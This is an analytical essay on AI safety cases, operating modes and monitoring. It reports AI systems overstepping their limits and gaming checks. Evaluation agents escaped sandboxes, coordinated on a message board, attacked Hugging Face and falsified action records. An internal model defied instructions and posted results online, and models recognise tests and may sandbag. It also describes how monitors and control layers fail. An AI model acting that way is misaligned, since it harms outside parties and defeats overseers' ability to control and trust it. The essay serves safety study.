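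A review of DeepMind's safety case alongside its safety framework and the model card could not establish whether the company had used the case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. This affects how much evidence a reviewer should demand, because a research paper can leave doubts for later work, while someone authorising deployment has to decide whether those doubts are acceptable now.

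The safety case was meant for "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether the term covered only DeepMind's researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search, Android and Gmail. Internal deployment might include both a model that helps a small research team and one that edits Android's code, although a mistake in Android could affect far more people.

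The case was also unclear about which system it covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone or the model with its long-term memory, tools and protective filters. DeepMind had not defined severe harm either, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the case covered harm from mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

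The reviewers were also concerned about how long the case would stay valid. It depends on the model lacking situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, but these abilities also make a model more useful, so its developer has a commercial reason to improve them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a sub-argument stating what behaviour would show that the case no longer holds.

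The reviewers then challenged DeepMind's argument that, because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth to do so. They pointed to two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

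Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so it is a weaker counterexample than they suggest. CrowdStrike is a good one, because a single bad change passed through ordinary controls and did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. A model with permission to make such changes might need very little stealth. The example shows that the stealth requirement depends on what the model can change, so the argument again depends on the scope, which is undefined. It does not show that a model could do this at Google, where the controls may be better.

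The team also described how harm might build up across several models. Staff who come to rely on AI could let their safety checks weaken, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Tests of the later model alone would miss this change in the organisation.

### The RobotCorp example

Four months later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through a much narrower case. RobotCorp is a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. It wants to use a frontier AI coding agent, a model that can program on its own, to write code for its products. The paper covers only harm from scheming, so the robots' other hazards would need their own analysis.

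Their method requires a written account of four things:

- The decision, in enough detail for someone to be accountable for the outcome.
- The choice of how to frame that decision, with reasons.
- The safety argument and its evidence.
- The system to be deployed and the environment in which it operates.

An engineer reading the RobotCorp case would know that the code goes into robots near people, but a reader of DeepMind's case has to guess what the code is for, because "internal deployment" doesn't specify it. The RobotCorp case also includes a search for simplifications in the argument and a check of whether each was true enough for the decision. For the invented cooling tank, this check would have covered whether "material is always ten days old" was true enough to support the 60°C claim.

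The case also deals with change more directly. It includes challenges about the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the model's capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products. RobotCorp could withdraw the coding agent within minutes, but code the agent had written would still be running in customers' factories.

Barrett and his co-authors chose this scenario partly because DeepMind's case could serve as a ready-made component, much as a pump supplier's test certificate can form part of a plant's safety case. But DeepMind's case covers internal deployment, and RobotCorp would be an outside customer with different tools and oversight, so it would need a new argument to show that the result applies to its own deployment. The co-authors withdrew one justification about oversight that they had inherited, and they concluded that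 customers would benefit from component safety cases, which frontier developers do not currently provide.

RobotCorp is an exercise, so it is weak evidence about how the method would work under a real deadline. The team designed tests of whether a decision-maker understood the case, but nobody took them.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and the model often has to run code or use other tools to get them, so training is an operating mode in its own right. OpenAI had learned this in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

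OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The fullest summary of the proposal is by the financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation should cover three layers:

- **Alignment training** reduces the chance that the model learns to misbehave, partly by finding and repairing training tasks that reward cheating.
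- **Containment** limits what the model can reach, through a restricted environment and protection for the systems around it.
- **Monitoring** detects misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Another staff member then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the evidence.

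The dissenting report is a sensible answer to Leveson's concern about confirmation bias, but independent review can fail. Nimrod's independent adviser signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it. The training team's duty to respond to the dissenting report makes a similar failure less likely here, although the dissenter still works for the company that wants the run to continue.

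Under the proposal, OpenAI should also start a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. This rule would work well for a flaw that a security team finds and reports. But like the US rule on changes at nuclear plants, it could miss gradual changes in practice that nobody reports.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. Covering training partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases neglect development. However, Feakins and colleagues also warn against splitting a safety case into separate stages, because decisions in one stage affect the others. Nuclear engineers analyse operating modes separately, which can make each analysis clearer, but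 someone still has to analyse the transitions between them. For example, an AI model that learns to hide cheating in training could continue to do so in internal use.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the proposal would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was unsure whether it would be enough.

By November, the requirement had widened. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service that gives every research task its own identifier, whether for training, testing or data processing. The software running the model requests permission from this service before producing a response. Any task in which the model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

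This could help find unanalysed modes because it lists the tasks in use. OpenAI also checks for models that staff are running outside the system. But an auditor would still have to check that each approved case describes what the task now does, much as NRC staff did for refuelling in 1996.

### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, follows a model through three stages and names four kinds of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. A sandbox is a restricted environment that should prevent a program from affecting anything outside it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises the access and protections in the two internal stages.

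| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A restricted environment with no live internet | Several layers of isolation, with monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack messages, company code and infrastructure | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' tasks and whatever tools they connect | Protections against misuse and misalignment at scale |

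Moving a model from research to internal deployment changes its operating mode, even if the model itself is identical. The model gains access to systems that the sandbox had blocked, and OpenAI says that the company relies more on alignment and monitoring at that stage. A safety argument that was sound in research because the model could not reach the company's code would no longer apply after internal deployment.

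OpenAI also uses evidence from one stage when making decisions about another. Its *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, is fairly open about the limits of doing so. Monitoring internal work shows how models with substantial access behave on real tasks, but the results reflect researchers' habits and may not apply elsewhere. Evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

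Tests can also overstate how often models fail in real use. Models that often reasoned about whether they were in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. However, a developer who used the results to estimate real failure rates could have been wrong.

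### Can the system lose a layer?

OpenAI calls its arrangement "defense in depth", a term from military planning that nuclear engineers also use. If one layer fails, the others should hold. A counterpart to the single-failure criterion would have to require a test of this at each stage, with the layer whose loss would do the most harm removed.

DeepMind's safety case has some redundancy because it is based on the premise that the model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. If one finding of inability is wrong, the conclusion still holds as long as the other is right. But this redundancy covers only the two test results, not the premise. If severe harm does not require stealth, as the CrowdStrike example suggests, the conclusion could fail even if the stealth result is correct.

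The control argument comes closer to a complete analysis of failed safeguards. An online outline of AI safety cases describes control evaluations as an extension of tests in which a team plays a malicious user. In a control evaluation, the model is the attacker, so the analysts in effect assume that alignment has failed and check whether monitoring and restrictions still work. A complete analysis would also include removing the monitoring to see whether the restrictions alone would be enough.

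OpenAI has begun to do part of this. It gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, then tests whether its safeguards would detect and contain the failure. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards that block a bad action also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done without them. Nobody has published results from going through OpenAI's three stages and removing each layer in turn.

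If the control service stops working, the software refuses all model requests until the service returns. By November this applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days. This approach, known as failing safe, is better than letting models continue without supervision. It does not help if the service is working but the monitor misses a problem, because the service then gets no signal to stop anything.

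Timing matters as much as the number of layers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were then expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour could therefore pass before a pause even if both targets were met. The November service stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and a monitor can trigger it directly, which could remove most of that delay.

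Whether an hour is acceptable depends on the mode. In a sandbox with no route out, the model might do little harm in that time. Knight Capital lost its $460 million in 45 minutes, so an hour could be far too long for a model that can change systems used by customers. A safety case that gave one response time for all three stages would have the same weakness as the tank's two-hour allowance for starting a spare pump.

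Monitoring coverage has also varied by mode. Before August, OpenAI monitored high-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning. It then extended monitoring to more work involving tools, including all tool-using training and evaluations for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. It estimated that this added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The extra computing gives a company a reason to leave some modes unmonitored, and those modes then have one fewer layer of protection than a general description of the system would suggest.

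### Causes shared between layers

Alignment, containment and monitoring work in different ways, which is a strength. For example, a badly configured network should not make a model more deceptive. But some causes could weaken several of these layers at once.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of being aware of testing than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model with both abilities could behave well in alignment tests and then conceal its reasons for misbehaving in use. The documentation does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra did this, but the possibility means that a safety case should not multiply the chances of alignment testing and monitoring failing as if they were independent.

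The same concern applies to outside assessments. In November, OpenAI engaged four organisations to examine its models, and it said their first assessments would complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not make them attempt it.
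3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

An assessor's confidence that there have been no attempts during internal use depends partly on being able to detect them, so the four claims are not fully independent. If the fourth claim is false, the evidence for the third is weaker, and perhaps the evidence for the second too. Apollo's remit includes detectability as a separate question, which is a good way to expose this dependence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that another assessor, METR, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

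AI systems that guard against other AI systems are another possible shared cause of failure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model and the model it defends against come from the same base model or similar training data, they might share a blind spot. A defending model from another developer could help, although two developers may train on much of the same text.

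Barrett and colleagues add that someone could attack the assurance system itself. A model or intruder able to alter test results or activity records could make several layers look sound. OpenAI's September proposal includes tamper-proof records of what agents do. These would protect the evidence after an incident, but a safety case would also have to cover the test results and monitoring software it relies on.

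### What EU and California rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain how they review their assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", and how they manage risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

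The public part of the duty is narrower. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company that gave an internal agent new tools would therefore not have to publish one, though it might have to mention the change in its next confidential summary. The law does not define "extensively", so a company could reasonably argue that a short trial by twenty engineers does not qualify, even if those engineers had access to important systems.

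The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that pose systemic risk. Before placing one on the market, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report must also explain why the risk is acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

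Meeting that last requirement comes close to defining an operating envelope. Signatories must also update the report if they have reason to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include new tools, further training, more computing power when the model runs, a material change in how people use it, and serious incidents. Signatories must normally update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

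The EU rules cover internal use less clearly than California's do. The AI Act's explanatory text exempts other models used purely internally, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, many duties are triggered by placing a model on the market, so it is arguable whether they cover a model that a company uses for months and never releases.

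Neither set of rules requires a developer to show that each mode would remain safe if one safeguard were lost. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain its compliance, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development and after deployment. To find out whether a particular internal use had been assessed, a regulator would have to ask for the assessment itself.

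## Where AI practice has fallen outside the analysed scope

Developers and users often run AI models in ways that published safety evidence does not cover. Some cases from 2025 and 2026 involved routine work, while others began with a misconfigured test. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the developer had analysed, what people did, whether they did it routinely, and whether the safety conclusion failed under those conditions.

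### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this as "routine testing". To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards in its products and relied on isolation instead. Each agent (a model working on a task with tools) ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended agents on different tasks to have no contact.

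Both kinds of isolation failed. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

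Both failures involved the package service that supplied the sandboxes' software. OpenAI hosted the service, many agents shared it, and it could reach the internet. Agents used it both to exchange messages and to get out of their sandboxes. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service. An analyst applying the single-failure criterion could have found that both kinds of isolation depended on the service by assuming it was compromised, without knowing about those flaws.

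OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls designed so that compromising one task or supporting service is not enough to open a route to the internet or other internal networks. This is close to a single-failure criterion for containment, though OpenAI adopted it only after the incident.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, although OpenAI checked the monitors against an incident it already understood.

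After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. A safety case that measured this rate in the product and applied it to the evaluations could therefore have understated the risk by the same factor, even with the same model and tasks. In the transfer bound, *c* is this change in how often a mode fails.

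### Outlier or drift

OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" with three ingredients: impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goals. But each of these was fairly ordinary in OpenAI's research. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI also deliberately let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. And agents had been leaving each other messages since May:

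| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to reach files that its sandbox blocked, and failed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access and activity on the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package service. OpenAI found that they had compromised it and took it offline |
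| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI received another alert, investigated, and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this history as a series of missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have acted earlier on some of them. The company says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security flaw, fixed it, and went back to the same mode of testing.

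"Outlier" is a poor description of the conditions, though it may still fit the outcome, since none of the earlier episodes led to a comparable attack on another company. Similarly, the "emergency" label at Millstone described how the analysts thought of full-core offloads, not how often workers carried them out.

OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. Some of these workarounds had earned the model rewards, which made it more likely to use them again. Training thus unintentionally helped workarounds persist, much as engineers on the Dali passed one to their successors through notes and old emails.

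The outside investigators can confirm only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation were outside their remit. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they noted. The evidence that staff missed warnings therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself, which has little reason to invent it but may not have found or published all of it.

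### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured, and the breaches went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches involved three models, one of them for internal use only.

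The safety of such a test depends on the model being unable to harm anyone outside it, and here a setup error made that assumption false. Nobody had chosen the faulty setup as a way of working, so the case is closer to the worker who puts a second canister in the glovebox than to the full-core offloads at Millstone. Still, three breaches over several months suggest either one error that went unnoticed or several separate ones. Either way, a routine check of the configuration before each test would have been a sensible safeguard.

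Anthropic's explanation of the incidents became controversial. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sets out complaints by a critic, Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that its models had misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation.

The first explanation was incomplete. The misconfiguration gave the models access to real organisations, but a model also had to attack them. If the models are too prone to attack systems outside their task, correcting the setup is not enough, because the same thing could happen the next time a connection is open by mistake, including in a product.

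Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. It also added real-time monitoring to tests of web search, which still need a connection. These restrictions mean Anthropic learns less about how its models behave online, which is how many customers use them.

### Internal use before release

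On 20 July 2026, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it published an account of a long-running internal model whose access it had paused. The model had made news in May for its mathematics. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

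OpenAI responded well in some respects. Although no law required it to, it recorded the misbehaviour, took the model away from staff who liked using it, improved the safeguards and then made the model available internally again. But it did not disclose the GitHub incident until at least ten weeks afterwards, which means the incident had happened by about 11 May. So OpenAI had direct evidence, two months before the Hugging Face attack, that one of its internal models could get out of a restricted environment.

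Internal use of models is routine and growing. According to Transformer, the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. With internal use growing this fast, a safety argument about it could go out of date within months.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on standards for controlling AI, compares these incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. Hugging Face, for example, was not taking part in OpenAI's test. Safety cases that begin at release, by contrast, tend to assume that outsiders are at risk only once customers have the model.

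Published analyses can also fall behind the models in use. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that neither the report nor METR's review of it applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that existed by the time of the review. Anthropic had clearly stated the limits of its analysis, as ONR would expect, but readers needed another source to learn about the risk from Anthropic's most capable model.

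State laws do little to close this gap. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, told Transformer that these laws require companies to publish more about their safety practices but set no minimum standard for them. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan. The auditors will not have to judge whether the plan is good, so a company whose plan omits an operating mode could still pass.

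### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards are more dependable in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Users entered this mode through ordinary use, by continuing the conversation.

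Developers often measure safety with single messages. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that three of its models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that the product normally gives the model, to see the model's underlying tendencies. The results are informative about the model, but the tests differ from ordinary use in conversation length and setup.

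Research often has the same gap between what is analysed and what happens in practice. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) finds that most evaluations present a user's distress in a single message, and that the few that vary how it is presented mostly concern suicide. In one earlier study of longer conversations, models became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user disclosed it several times, but 14% of their responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting.

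Anthropic made a similar criticism of single-message tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026. People often obtain harmful information by gradually escalating their requests, so a good first answer is weak evidence that the fifth will also be good. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user disguises a romance scam as a search for a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal that the user is looking for a vulnerable person. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user so that each message can respond to the previous answer. It also recommends failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate.

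That scoring rule would give long conversations worse results even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a bad answer, independently each time. Over 20 answers, the chance of at least one bad one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To show that safeguards weaken, a tester would have to compare the failure rate of a later answer, such as the twentieth, with that of the first. The distinction may not matter much to a user in crisis, since one bad answer could be enough to cause harm, but it matters to an engineer because a model that gets worse during a conversation needs a different remedy from one that has more chances to fail.

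Models can look either safer or less safe in longer conversations than on single requests. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single harmful requests and with repeated attempts over several messages. For eight of them, the attackers' success rates in the two tests differed by more than 15 percentage points, but not all in the same direction. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded 34% of the time with single requests and 8% of the time over several messages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that did well on single requests but much worse over several messages. A developer therefore can't estimate a model's safety in longer conversations by subtracting a standard amount from its single-message score.

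The user's behaviour matters, as does the number of messages. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations with teenagers who varied in how much they disclosed, whether they accepted help, and whether they pushed back when a chatbot set a limit. The chatbots failed to meet 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. Telling them that the user might be a teenager reduced the failure rate to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Pushback also made them more likely to fail on questions about diagnosis, medication and drug use. These failure rates are high, but simulated teenagers may differ from real ones, and the criteria were designed to find problems.

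Developers do give long conversations some attention. *Building safeguards for Claude* says that Anthropic's pre-release tests include extended conversations. Claims based on single-message scores are still a problem, because a customer might reasonably take them as a guide to the whole product. To address this, Anthropic's guidance for evaluators asks them to match a test's environment and means of access to the risk they want to make a claim about.

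### Automatic approval of agents' actions

Many coding agents can ask the user for approval before they edit a file or run a command. Human approval is attractive in a safety argument because a person can prevent a harmful action, but users can also tell the agent to go ahead without asking.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its developer API. New Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who like to leave an agent alone use the product more. Either way, working without step-by-step approval is a common operating mode, especially among experienced users.

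Suppose a safety argument assumes that users check every action and catch 90% of the harmful ones, so that 10 in every 100 get through. If users approve everything automatically in 40% of sessions, and harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, 46 in every 100 harmful actions get through. Six come from the supervised sessions and 40 from the others. Users would still catch 90% of the harmful actions they check, but that figure would no longer describe the product's overall safety.

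Some findings in Anthropic's study can be used to defend automatic approval. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval of each step with looser supervision, which could work better than clicking "yes" hundreds of times without reading. They may also save automatic approval for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. The study shows that a developer who relies on human approval also needs evidence about sessions with automatic approval, though it does not show that those sessions cause more harm.

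Another model can do some of the checking. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines actions that need special permission and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on parts of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each part. The reviewer would itself need testing, like the automatic protection on a ship's electrical network.

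Turning a model into an agent can affect its safety even if users approve every step. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares agents for scientific work with the models they run on. In several cases, the agent refused less often than the model, and harmful requests succeeded much more often. The single-request test used only 50 prompts, each run three times, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are a good reason not to assume that a safety result for a model also covers every agent that uses it.

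### When a model recognises a test

In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report that the company's models sometimes recognised they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do this more consistently than researchers can detect. It also warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, for example to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

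There is experimental evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models opportunities to act covertly against their instructions. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. A low rate of misbehaviour in such a test may therefore partly reflect how obvious the test was.

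Ordinary differences between operating modes do not depend on whether anyone is watching. A cooling tank warms at the same rate whether or not an inspector is present, so the inspector can learn about an untested mode by testing it. But if an AI model recognises a test, the result describes its behaviour in recognised tests, however closely the tools and tasks match real use. Running a thousand more such tests would make that estimate more precise, but it would be no more informative about the model's behaviour in real use. Developers can't reliably discard the recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

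The error can also run in either direction, so a developer cannot allow for it simply by adding a safety margin. Some of OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were in an evaluation, and behaved badly largely because they were trying to satisfy an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that many of them had already worked out a way to produce the required answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained the answer. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check this.

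Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records contained successful, small-scale falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the records that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. An AI safety case may therefore need evidence that the system has not altered its own records, which investigators at Texas City did not need for the distillation tower's level readings.

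Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. US regulators accused the company of this in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on the road. Engineers had written the rule that the cars followed, so investigators could look for it in the software. But nobody writes such a rule into a language model, and researchers can't yet reliably find one by examining the model's internal workings.

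Measuring behaviour in ordinary use, the remedy that worked for diesel cars, is also promising for AI. Simulations based on real conversations are harder for a model to distinguish from normal work, and monitoring real use avoids the problem of realism altogether. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, and a model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored. Kumari reports that Anthropic also considers this possible.

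Researchers disagree about how much confidence the existing tests justify. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably has no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous, but was only "moderately confident" of this. Redwood Research argues that current evidence does not strongly support such claims. It thinks that neither tests of models' abilities nor auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it, are enough. Clean test results are therefore weaker evidence against a hidden flaw in Mythos Preview than they would be for a pump, though this does not show that the model has one.

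### How closely these cases resemble the industrial ones

| Case | Assumed condition | Practised mode | Routine? | Did the safety conclusion fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber tests | Agents cannot reach each other or the internet | Persistent agents sharing one package service, without the usual monitoring | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Models cannot affect outside organisations | Tests with a faulty setup | The tests were, but the fault was an error | Yes, at three organisations |
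| OpenAI's internal model | The model stays within its restrictions | Staff use before release | Yes | Yes, with little known harm |
| Long conversations | Single messages predict behaviour | Exchanges of many messages | Yes | Yes, for some models in tests |
| Automatic approval | A person checks each action | Nobody checks beforehand | Yes, for many users | Not shown |

The industrial comparison works best where developers state a narrow condition and use then spreads beyond it. Automatic approval is a good example, because many experienced users adopt it to save work, just as the Dali's crew used the flushing pump to save work. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack also partly supports the comparison. Among the causes, the company lists its failure to extend its product safeguards to all internal evaluations, which meant that safeguards differed between operating modes.

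One could object that some of these incidents were test errors and provide little evidence about drift. Anthropic took this view of its own breaches in its letter to Congress, and OpenAI's description of an outlier suggests a similar view. The objection is reasonable for Anthropic, where the obvious fix is to configure the tests correctly. It is weaker for OpenAI, which ran the evaluations as planned, learned that agents were using the package service in unintended ways, and resumed testing.

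A routine operating mode that nobody has analysed is still a gap, and arguably a more basic one than a departure from an analysed mode. "Drift" is a misleading word for it, because there was no analysed mode to drift from. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their test results indicate that a model is safe. Without that explanation, there may be no operating envelope to compare with practice. At Millstone, an engineer could find the word "emergency" in the safety report and count the offloads. In several of the AI cases, someone would first have to write down what the company was assuming.

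AI developers can record nearly everything a model does, an advantage over the owners of power stations and ships. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour and gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand full transcripts. NRC staff checking refuelling practice in 1996 had mostly procedures and interviews to work with. With records like OpenAI's, a developer could count how often each operating mode occurs and compare the modes it observes with its safety case every day.

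OpenAI had records of the message board in May and an alert about it in June, but nobody with authority read them and stopped the tests. BP's managers likewise never looked at computer records of high liquid levels at Texas City. OpenAI has responded with automatic alerts, clearer rules on who can stop a run, and wider monitoring. These changes should make the records more useful, provided the monitoring also detects new kinds of problems.

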